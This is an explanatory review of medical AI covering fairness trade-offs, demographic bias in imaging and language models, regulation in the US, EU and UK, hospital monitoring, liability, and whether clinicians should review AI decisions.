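A system has equal sensitivity if it finds the same share of ill people in each group. It has equal predictive value if a positive result is equally likely to be correct in each group. It is calibrated within groups if its probabilities are accurate for each group, so that 60% of the people given a 60% risk in each group are ill. A system usually can't meet all three standards at once when the disease is more common in one group than another.

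Suppose a model gives each patient a 60% or 10% risk of being ill, and a hospital flags those at 60%. Groups A and B have 100 patients each. In group A, 60 patients are flagged and 36 of them are ill, while 4 of the other 40 are ill. In group B, 20 patients are flagged and 12 of them are ill, while 8 of the other 80 are ill. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with sensitivity raised to match |
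|---|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| People flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Ill people flagged | 36 | 12 | 18 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 23% |

A positive result is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but the model misses 10% of the ill people in group A and 40% of those in group B. To find 18 of the 20 ill people in group B, the hospital would have to flag another 60 people, each with a 10% risk of being ill. This would find six more ill people but raise 54 more false alarms, so a positive result would then be much less likely to be correct in group B than in group A.

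A better model could narrow the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values, but could rarely remove it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that the two are compatible only in special cases, such as when the model makes no errors or the condition is equally common in both groups.

The choice between the measures therefore depends on what the hospital does with the result. If a missed case is fatal and a false alarm leads only to another scan, equal sensitivity matters more. If a positive result leads to surgery, it needs to be equally trustworthy for patients in both groups. None of the measures can detect a biased label. The cost algorithm was well calibrated for cost, and researchers found the problem only when they compared its scores with how ill patients were.

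### Can a model use race without being told it?

A model can use a patient's race even when race is left out of its inputs. Gichoya and colleagues trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images alone and tested them on external datasets. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and breast density combined with age gave 0.61, so neither explains the result. The models could still identify race after the researchers filtered the images until no anatomy was recognisable.

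In the study by Yang, Liu and colleagues, three experienced radiologists did little better than chance at guessing patients' race from chest X-rays. A radiologist checking a model's output would therefore have no way of noticing that the model had relied on race.

AI models can predict race better from some kinds of data than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from heart ultrasound. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differed between racial groups. However, in *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

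A model's ability to recognise a patient's group is harmless in itself, but it becomes harmful if the model uses the group as a shortcut, as the COVID-19 models described earlier could do with age.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found evidence consistent with such shortcuts. They trained thousands of models and measured how much information about age, race and sex each one contained. Models with more of this information generally had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For age, the gaps reached 30 percentage points. This correlation does not prove that the models used the information.

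### Newer X-ray models

Biased labels can't be the whole explanation if models trained without them have the same gaps. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports instead of from a list of diagnoses. On 666 X-rays, it roughly matched or outperformed three radiologists at detecting three conditions, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its rates of missed disease differed more between men and women, Black and white patients, and younger and older patients than the radiologists' rates did.

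The written reports may still have passed on radiologists' biases, so the result does not rule out biased training data. The test set was also small, with only 666 X-rays. If it has the same mix of patients as the full collection, only about 36 of them come from Black patients, and fewer show any one disease. This makes the size of the racial gap much less certain than its direction.

A larger test used 39,053 X-rays from Spain. For 31 of 48 findings, the rate of missed cases differed between men and women by more than five percentage points. For 45 of the 48, it differed by more than 20 points between people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of these comparisons involve very few patients. The gap for breathing tubes in the neck was 100 points, but only 163 X-rays showed one.

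### Skin tone

The 2025 dermatology review found an AUC of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. If the system's scores for people with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width, a clinic that accepts false alarms for 20% of healthy people in each group would find about 81% of cases on lighter skin and 67% on darker skin.

The direction of this result is plausible, since image collections contain mostly lighter skin, but readers can't tell which studies produced the pooled figures. The review says that six studies reported results by skin tone but cites only three papers for them. One of the three is a two-page article from 2018, although all the studies in the review date from 2020 or later.

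Part of the gap may also come from differences in the disease itself. Melanoma in people with dark skin more often grows on the palms or soles or under the nails, where PanDerm sometimes missed it. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare the same types of lesion on different skin tones.

### How language models respond to a patient's description

Researchers can test a language model for bias by changing a patient's description while keeping the medical facts the same. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as high-income, and mental health assessments more often for some patients described as LGBTQIA+.

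Chinese models have similar problems. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three and found that their advice varied with patients' sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, though less often with education. One, Qwen, estimated that women needed less pain medication and suggested transferring uninsured patients more often.

Different advice is sometimes justified. Homelessness, for example, raises the risk of some infections and makes it harder to recover at home, so a good doctor might take it into account. But a patient's description should change the advice only if it changes the likely disease or the best treatment, and a high income seems unlikely to make a brain scan more necessary. Models can also exaggerate real differences between groups. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* describes a study in which GPT-4, asked to write a case of the inflammatory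 disease sarcoidosis, made the patient Black 97% of the time. The disease is more common in Black Americans, but many patients are white.

These tests may also miss some bias. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus warn that few aspects of discrimination can be tested by something as easy as changing a name. If doctors write shorter notes about some patients, a model will have less information about them, and changing one word in an otherwise identical case will not reveal the effect.

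### French and English

The language of the question also matters. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 180 written cases in French and English. Two physicians scored each answer out of 18, with three points for the final diagnosis and 15 for the reasoning.

| Model | English advantage, in points out of 18 (95% confidence interval) | Full marks for diagnosis, English | Full marks for diagnosis, French |
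|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.27) | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 (0.10 to 0.64) | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.49 (0.25 to 0.73) | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.91 (0.66 to 1.17) | 68.1% | 63.3% |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.78 (0.28 to 1.28) | 26.4% | 20.6% |

Four models scored higher in English than in French, but only Llama's final diagnoses were significantly better in English. The other three scored lower in French mainly because of their reasoning, such as failing to mention other possible diseases. Choosing a better model would have helped a French-speaking doctor much more than switching to English, since o3 in French outscored every other model in English.

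o3 had no overall gap, although its typical score was the maximum of 18, which left little room for one to appear. Developers have released stronger models since, and these may have little or no gap in French. The study provides no such reassurance about languages with far less written text. Bazoge and colleagues expect larger gaps there but did not test any.

### Remedies and what they cost

Changing a biased label addresses the cause of the bias directly, and Obermeyer and colleagues did it without a new kind of algorithm. But someone who understands both the disease and the records has to find a better label, and there may not be a perfect one. Even a count of chronic illnesses leaves out those that no doctor has diagnosed.

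Collecting more data from a missing group helps a model learn how disease looks in that group and lets researchers measure how much worse the model works for it. Collecting this data can be slow and expensive for rare diseases, and it does not correct wrong labels.

A hospital can also set a separate threshold for each group, which takes few resources and no retraining. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe several drawbacks. Thresholds for small groups are unreliable, and the number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five age bands and six racial categories already make 60 groups. People may also describe their race differently at different times.

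Sometimes the only way to make a system perform equally well for all groups is to make it worse for some patients. In the earlier example, the hospital could equalise sensitivity by finding 24 of the 40 ill people in group A instead of 36. Twelve more people would go undiagnosed, and nobody in group B would benefit. That is hard to defend in medicine, where the aim is to find disease in both groups.

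Developers can instead change the training so that the model relies less on age, sex or race. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied the detection of an enlarged heart, the share of cases missed initially differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Several training methods closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. In another task, however, models with smaller gaps in errors had larger gaps in calibration, the same conflict as in the example above.

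The improvement also did not reliably carry over to new hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic that the researchers examined, the models that were fairest on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was weak. A hospital therefore cannot rely on the developer's fairness test alone and needs to measure the gaps among its own patients. The models that contained the least demographic information were often the fairest at new sites, which gives developers a way to choose between models before releasing them. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images, known as augmentation, made race harder for models to detect and improved fairness.

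### Clinicians are biased too

Even if an AI system performs worse for some patients, they would not necessarily be better off without it. Doctors also miss disease more often in some groups, which is why the labels used to train AI are biased. The gap between groups may grow or shrink when a hospital introduces AI, and that change is what matters to patients.

AI can be fairer than older tools. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* compared a machine-learning model with three older scoring systems that hospitals use to judge how ill patients are. Two of the older scores had statistically significant racial gaps in sensitivity, while the third and the new model did not. The new model was also more accurate overall. "Unbiased" is too strong, because a gap may exist even if it is not statistically significant, but replacing either of the two biased scores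 with the new model would probably have been an improvement.

AI can also have larger gaps between patient groups than clinicians do, as CheXzero did when compared with radiologists. Such direct comparisons are the most useful evidence on this question, but there are few of them.

### Access in poorer countries

According to the dermatology review, many low- and middle-income countries have fewer than one dermatologist per 100,000 people. A system that finds 67% of cancers on darker skin would be a poor substitute for a good dermatologist. It could still help people who would otherwise see no specialist, as long as a clinic can follow up positive results and patients don't take a negative result as proof that they are healthy.

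Some of the evidence from Africa is encouraging. Language models outscored ward doctors in the Johannesburg hospital study, though any benefit in the Kenyan trial appeared modest. Both studies involved trained staff and at least some access to tests, so they provide little evidence about places that lack both.

Accuracy also tends to be lowest where specialists are scarce. In the dermatology review, the AUC was 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 with smartphones. These figures come from different studies, but they suggest that a system's results in a specialist clinic overstate how well it would perform in a village.

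Imported systems may also be used on patients with diseases that the developers rarely saw. *The Case for Local AI Development* examines software that looks for tuberculosis on the chest X-rays of former miners in southern Africa. Many of these men have silicosis, lung scarring caused by dust, which can resemble tuberculosis. The paper argues that software trained on other populations loses accuracy in such a group, often unevenly, and recommends developing systems locally. Local development would require local X-rays with reliable diagnoses, which are expensive to collect, but a country needs some anyway to check whether an imported system works.

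## Who checks medical AI, and who answers when it fails?

No single organisation follows a medical AI system from its design to its use on patients. The manufacturer tests it, a regulator or certifier reviews the manufacturer's evidence, a hospital decides whether to buy it, and a clinician decides whether to trust it in a particular case. Each can assume that another has already looked for problems.

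The table shows what each party should check for an imaginary program that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays. The law requires only some of these checks, and the requirements differ between countries.

| Step | Who is responsible | What they should check |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Manufacturer | Correct labels, suitable training data, accuracy in each group of patients |
| Entry to the market | Regulator or certifier | Whether the evidence supports the stated use |
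| Purchase | Hospital | Accuracy on its own patients and X-ray machines |
| Use | Clinician | Whether the result makes sense for this patient |
| After installation | Hospital, manufacturer and regulator | Declining accuracy, incidents and updates |

### The United States: clearance by likeness

The FDA clears most AI devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must be as safe and effective as the old. The maker of the lung program could compare it with an older X-ray program, usually on stored images, without showing that patients live longer. Abulibdeh and colleagues list reliance on predicates as one reason so few devices have had rigorous trials.

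Small losses of accuracy can also add up. Suppose reviewers accept a new product if its sensitivity is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. After five generations, each compared only with the one before, a product that finds 80% of cancers could be sold as equivalent to one that found 90%. The FDA requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness for the riskiest devices, but few AI products are in that class.

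Updates raise a different problem, because a manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance, which discourages it from improving an AI model. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again. For example, the maker of the lung program might plan to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines and release the new version only if it still finds 90% of cancers in a fixed test set. The maker could not use that plan to make the program detect a second disease.

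Such a plan depends on a reliable test. Suppose a retrained version's true detection rate is 88% and the test set contains 200 cancers. The version has about a 22% chance of reaching the 90% pass mark by luck. If the manufacturer tried five such versions and their errors were unrelated, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one passed. A good plan therefore needs fresh test images or a limit on the number of attempts.

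### Which software escapes FDA review?

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. A program has to meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
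- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the program.

The lung program fails the first condition, so the FDA regulates it. A program that reads a doctor's notes and lists possible diagnoses with reasons might qualify for the exemption. The agency confirms in its revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), that its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

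The main revision concerns programs that give a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, a program had to offer a list of options to avoid review. Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) reports critics' objection that this forced developers to invent options even where medical guidelines pointed to one best choice. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the FDA intends to use "enforcement discretion", which means it does not plan to enforce the device rules against the program, even though the program may still legally be a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* finds the new wording a bit confusing, because a "specific" diagnostic output still fails the third condition.

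Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, since many of the old policies remain. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes a significant shift, and notes that the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the next day. The change is large for makers of programs that give a single answer, because they may no longer have to seek clearance. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so manufacturers will have to make the first judgement about what qualifies.

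The fourth condition offers less protection than it appears to. It assumes that doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. But in the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it. A program could therefore show its sources, escape FDA review and still mislead doctors.

Other US agencies oversee other parts of the process. One office sets transparency rules for health record software, the Medicare and Medicaid agency influences hospitals through payments, and states such as California add their own laws (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*). No agency coordinates them or has authority over a system's whole working life.

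### The European Union: two laws for one device

In the EU, manufacturers of most diagnostic software need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, adds further duties for high-risk systems, including AI products that fall under EU device law and need outside assessment. After debate among lawyers, a political agreement of 7 May 2026 confirmed that medical devices would stay in this category, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

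The AI Act adds requirements for the lung program that address several problems described earlier. The manufacturer must examine its training data for biases that could affect people's health, design the program to keep logs, and make sure a person can oversee and stop it. The Act also places duties on the hospital, whereas device law mostly concerns manufacturers. The hospital must assign competent people to oversee the program, monitor how it works, and suspend it if there is reason to think it is dangerous.

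These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, so that technical standards could be ready first. Both the European Parliament (by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions) and the Council, which represents national governments, approved the law.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
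| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A European hospital that buys the lung program in December 2026 therefore has to rely mainly on device law for another 20 months.

Manufacturers also face overlapping paperwork. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* notes that machinery makers won an exemption from the direct application of the AI Act, but medical device makers did not. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism that lets the European Commission limit particular duties where they overlap with device law. The rules may change again. While the omnibus was still under negotiation, DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* reported that the Commission's health department had separately proposed removing AI medical devices from the high-risk category, unless the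 Commission later put them back.

### The United Kingdom: accepted plans, few new rules

The UK has gone further in rethinking its system but has so far changed few rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on AI. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that existing rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls often have strong views or a commercial interest, so the figure does not measure public opinion.

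In September 2026, the commission made 44 recommendations. One is staged authorisation, which the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. Selected hospitals would use a new model under close supervision, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation only after the manufacturer showed good results there. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public search tool for safety information about each device, and stronger enforcement.

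The commission also made a recommendation about Class I, the category for the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers classify and register themselves. It found that many AI programs had entered the market this way, so there is little information about their risks and benefits. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that some of these programs may need more oversight before hospitals use them.

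On 6 October 2026, the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance on updates to AI devices by December 2026, a 2027 consultation on how to classify them, and a full timetable by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). It also opened applications for a third round of AI Airlock, a programme in which developers, regulators and health services test ways to monitor AI devices after hospitals have installed them. The government has committed only to exploring staged authorisation, so it may be some time before hospitals can use a model authorised this way.

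### Models without one intended use

Device rules depend on the manufacturer's intended use. The lung program looks for one disease on one kind of image, so reviewers know which patients to test it on and what counts as an error. A general-purpose language model can draft a letter, explain a blood test and suggest a diagnosis, and its answers vary with the wording of the question, so no test set can cover everything users may ask. If its developer does not intend it for medical use, the model usually falls outside device law, even if doctors consult it every day.

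A hospital may start to depend on such a model without deciding to. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses "workflow drift" to describe how an uncertified tool gradually comes to guide medical decisions. Voice software is a likely example. The MHRA does not regulate products intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest billing and diagnosis codes for a clinician to review. But a doctor who trusts the summaries may start asking the same software for a diagnosis, which would increase the risk to patients even though the manufacturer had changed nothing.

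One-time approval also suits these models poorly. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who chaired the UK commission's technology group, points out that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and can change after release. A hospital that uses a model over the internet may not control when the developer replaces it, so the hospital's local test results can suddenly go out of date.

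In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which handle text, images and other data. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve such models for health care, and that independent auditors examine widely used models after release and publish results broken down by age, race and disability. Developers, it says, should design models to perform well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy. This would restore something like an intended use and make testing easier, because a regulator can test whether a model suggests sound diagnoses for chest pain more easily than whether it answers medical questions in general. Governments do not have to follow the guidance, and it can't stop a doctor from using an ordinary chatbot.

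### What a hospital has to check for itself

A certificate can't show how the lung program will perform on a particular hospital's patients and X-ray machines. The hospital can find out by running the program for some weeks with the results hidden from doctors, and comparing those results with the eventual diagnoses. It can use the same data to choose a threshold and check whether the program performs worse for some groups of patients. Conteh and colleagues describe an emergency triage system called KATE that was accurate for 78.5% of adults but only 67.1% of children. A children's hospital that looked only at KATE's overall accuracy would overestimate how accurate it would be for its patients.

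Accuracy can also fall after installation, when the hospital buys new scanners or its mix of patients changes. Regulators have traditionally asked hospitals and manufacturers to report individual incidents, but *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* explains that this works poorly for gradual decline, because a single missed cancer looks like an ordinary error and the trend goes unnoticed and unreported.

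Even a careful hospital may take a long time to detect a decline. Suppose a hospital sees 25 lung cancers every three months, and the lung program's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The expected number of missed cancers per quarter rises from 2.5 to 5. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds six or more misses in a quarter, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of normal quarters, but only about a 38% chance of detecting the real decline in each quarter after it begins. It also has to wait for the missed cancers to be discovered. Hospitals could detect the problem sooner by pooling their results. They can also monitor figures that are available immediately, such as the share of X-rays the program flags, although a change in that share may only mean that the patients have changed.

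Monitoring protects patients only if somebody can act on the results. The hospital needs to name a person with the authority to switch the program off, agree beforehand on what would justify doing so, and keep enough staff who can work without it. Keeping such staff becomes harder if doctors lose skills by relying on AI.

### How many hospitals test their tools?

Conteh and colleagues cite three US studies that asked about both accuracy and bias, meaning unequal performance.

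| Hospitals studied | Assessed accuracy | Assessed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that had adopted AI | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| National survey that included models from record software companies | 61% | 44% |
| Hospitals in a study of quality measures, 2022–2025 | 52.6% | 48.6% |

The last row is calculated from the shares of hospitals that did not make each assessment. Conteh and colleagues call the 47.4% that did not assess accuracy a majority, but it is less than half. They also write that the 61% in the second row assessed accuracy "but not bias". That can't be right if another 44% assessed bias, because the two groups would total 105%. The figures make sense if many hospitals assessed both.

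The studies used different samples, so the differences between rows do not show a trend. Within each row, however, more hospitals assessed accuracy than bias. A hospital could report an assessment after checking one model on a few dozen patients, and a small hospital may have too few patients in some groups to measure differences between groups.

Fewer hospitals keep checking their tools after installation. In a national sample from 2024, 58.1% did so, and most of those did not monitor continuously for declining accuracy. Large hospitals, non-profit hospitals and those in a hospital system were more likely to use machine learning for tasks such as predicting patients' risks. A small independent hospital may have nobody who knows how to test a model, so simply requiring every hospital to do its own testing might lead to superficial testing or make small hospitals give up useful tools.

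### Has any governance framework made patients safer?

Researchers and official bodies have written many frameworks for governing medical AI, but there is little evidence on whether following one reduces harm. Conteh and colleagues screened 898 records for their review and included 22 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. Most of the others observed hospitals or interviewed people. The reviewers identified gaps in monitoring, fairness, accountability and hospitals' capacity to govern AI, and proposed a framework to fill them.

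Some of the studies report impressive results for patients. In one, the in-hospital death rate fell from 21.3% to 9.0% with a sepsis algorithm, but this is evidence about the algorithm, not about how the hospital governed it. In the study of quality measures, hospitals with AI had better trends in pneumonia deaths and hospital-acquired conditions, but worse trends in readmissions and sepsis treatment. These are associations, so they don't show whether AI or its governance caused the differences.

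The case for monitoring rests on other evidence. Conteh and colleagues describe a COVID-19 system with an AUC above 0.95 on public datasets but only about 0.70 in use at several hospitals. The hospital AUC stayed between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks, so nearly all the loss came with the move into hospitals rather than from later decline. A local test before use would probably have revealed the loss. This makes testing and monitoring sensible precautions, but it doesn't show which framework a hospital should choose or how much to spend on it. Researchers could find out by introducing a monitoring programme at different hospitals in random order and counting diagnostic errors before and after.

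### Who answers for a missed cancer?

Suppose a hospital buys new X-ray machines, and its AI program for detecting lung cancer works less well on their images. The program misses a tumour, the radiologist agrees with it, and the patient learns of the cancer a year later. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody has clearly assigned the tasks that would have prevented such an error, or nobody carries them out. She does not mean that no law applies. She separates four kinds of responsibility.

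| Kind of responsibility | Question in the lung case |
|---|---|
| Legal liability | Who must compensate the patient? |
| Professional accountability | Did the radiologist read the X-ray with proper care? |
| Institutional governance | Why did the hospital not test the program on its new machines? |
| Regulatory oversight | Did the manufacturer warn about untested machines, and should the regulator act? |

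The answers can differ. The radiologist may have read the X-ray as carefully as any colleague would have, and the manufacturer may have met every condition of its clearance, while the hospital governed the program badly. A court could order compensation without anybody losing a professional licence. The hospital and the regulator would still have to make the program safe for the next patient.

Agyei examines four cases, including the Epic Sepsis Model and the algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. Neither the manufacturer, the health systems nor the doctors had a clear duty to ask whether cost was a fair measure of illness. In another case, eye screening in Thailand, Google researchers reported in 2020 that an AI system rejected about a fifth of the photographs nurses had taken, often because the clinic's lighting was poor. A regulator checking only the algorithm would have missed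 this problem.

Agyei proposes assigning responsibilities at each stage of a system's life, with arrangements for monitoring, investigating incidents, telling patients what happened and offering them redress. Most of these duties would be new, and she says existing law does not necessarily impose them.

### How the law might decide

In 2022, *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* quoted legal scholars who found "essentially no case law" on liability for medical AI. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* gives the example of a triage tool that classes chest pain as non-urgent before the patient has a heart attack. The clinician, the developer and the hospital could each be responsible, and the article concludes that there is no clear legal answer.

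General principles still allow some predictions. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* explains that responsibility often depends on whether the error came from a faulty algorithm or improper use, and on how much the system does by itself. Regulators usually have legal immunity. When a tool only assists, the doctor is likely to remain responsible for a missed disease. The radiologist in the lung case might therefore face the claim, although the hospital and the manufacturer were better placed to know that the new machines had made the program less accurate.

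The same principles could make doctors reject good advice. According to the 2022 article, a doctor may be liable for harming a patient by following an AI recommendation that departs from standard care. A doctor who gives standard care instead has a familiar defence, even if the AI was right. This may partly explain why physicians were reluctant to adopt correct advice in the trials described earlier, but it can't be the main reason, because those trials used written cases with no legal risk.

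Some rules are becoming clearer. AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes, so a patient has to bring a claim against a person or an organisation. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, published guidance in September 2026 on how its schemes apply to AI. A revised EU directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for it without having been negligent. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume this in some difficult cases.

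The UK commission wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to specify who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden. For the lung program, a contract could require the hospital to report any change of X-ray machine and the manufacturer to supply a test for it. Patients are not party to these contracts, so the commission also asked the government to make sure that patients have access to redress.

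### Do heavier rules keep useful tools from patients?

Rules that delay an effective system can lead to deaths. In the CONCERN trial, four fewer patients died per 1,000 admissions with the warning system. If that result held elsewhere, a rule that delayed the system by a year at a hospital with 10,000 annual admissions would lead to about 40 more deaths, and none would appear in an incident report. Rules may also favour large companies, because much of the cost of approval is the same however many hospitals buy the product. If approval costs £1 million, a company with ten customers has to recover £100,000 from each, while one with 500 has to recover only £2,000.

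The calculation for CONCERN works because a large trial had already found a benefit. Most tools have no such result. Yin and colleagues' pooled estimate for predictive alerts was compatible with either a large fall or a large rise in deaths, so faster approval would also bring harmful tools to patients sooner. Staged authorisation is meant to avoid the choice between speed and safety by giving some patients a new tool early while researchers collect the missing evidence.

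Supporters of regulation add that hospitals and patients won't use tools they distrust. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy for this reason. Public support in the UK appears conditional. In workshops with 78 members of the public, participants put accuracy first and saw human oversight as a critical condition. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life science companies, asked for proportionate rules and clear, predictable routes to market. Predictability matters most to small companies, which can't afford to prepare for several possible outcomes.

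The objection is strongest where rules add work without adding information. The FDA's old insistence on a list of options is one example, and asking a European manufacturer to document the same risk under two laws could be another. The objection is weaker against local testing and monitoring, which give a hospital information it can't get elsewhere. Those checks still need staff and money. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the UK commission's research partner, says the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to carry them out. Staged authorisation also depends on hospitals' resources, because the commission suggests starting with hospitals that can show they are ready. Patients at well-staffed hospitals would then get promising tools first, and the early evidence would come from hospitals where AI is easiest to use safely.

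## Should AI assist clinicians or decide alone?

Most rules on medical AI assume that a clinician makes the final decision, and most evidence reviews recommend the same arrangement. The argument for it has four premises:

- AI's accuracy varies from one hospital to another.
- Its errors fall more heavily on some groups of patients.
- Few organisations watch it closely once it is in use.
- A clinician who reviews its output will catch enough errors to limit the harm.

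If all four are true, AI should inform clinicians instead of acting without their review.

### Which premises hold up?

There is strong evidence that AI's accuracy varies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for AI alone, but the prediction interval for a new programme ran from 0.73 to 0.96. There is also good evidence that AI performs better for some groups than others and that oversight is limited, although nobody knows how common large performance gaps are.

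These are reasons to distrust AI, but they don't show that having a clinician review its output solves the problem. Clinicians also vary in accuracy and miss more disease in some groups. The case for using AI to assist clinicians therefore depends mainly on whether their review works, and that premise has the weakest support.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a smaller study, ten British readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but 39% when they used an AI system that had missed them. These experiments show that radiologists' review of AI suggestions can fail badly, but both included far more AI errors than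 a hospital would normally see, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails in practice.

Reviewers tend to recommend using AI to assist clinicians, whatever they find about its accuracy. Where AI does worse than experts, its errors are a reason to keep a doctor in charge. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that AI performed about as well as radiologists, and supports using it as a second reader but not as a replacement. Lu and colleagues found that AI outscored clinicians at telling pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis, but did not call it superior.

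This caution is often reasonable, because AI's lead can disappear in a more realistic test. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast imaging, AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on standard mammograms in reader studies, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings of consecutive screening patients, the two performed about equally. But accuracy results can't justify a recommendation that stays the same whatever they show, so that recommendation needs direct evidence that review by clinicians makes AI safer.

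### When review lowers accuracy

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue that physician review often makes AI perform worse. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA opinion article, they predict that AI alone will outperform both physicians and physician-AI teams at five tasks, including taking a patient's history, listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests. They expect it to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

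An invented example shows how a clinician's review could do harm. Suppose the clinician corrects 60% of an AI system's errors but overturns 4% of its correct answers. The table shows the results in 1,000 cases with a weaker and a stronger system.

| | AI wrong in 20% of cases | AI wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the clinician corrects | 120 | 30 |
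| Correct answers the clinician overturns | 32 | 38 |
| Errors after review | 112 | 58 |

The same clinician prevents 88 errors when reviewing the weaker system but adds eight when reviewing the stronger one. This second review could still be worthwhile if the clinician caught the dangerous errors and added only harmless ones.

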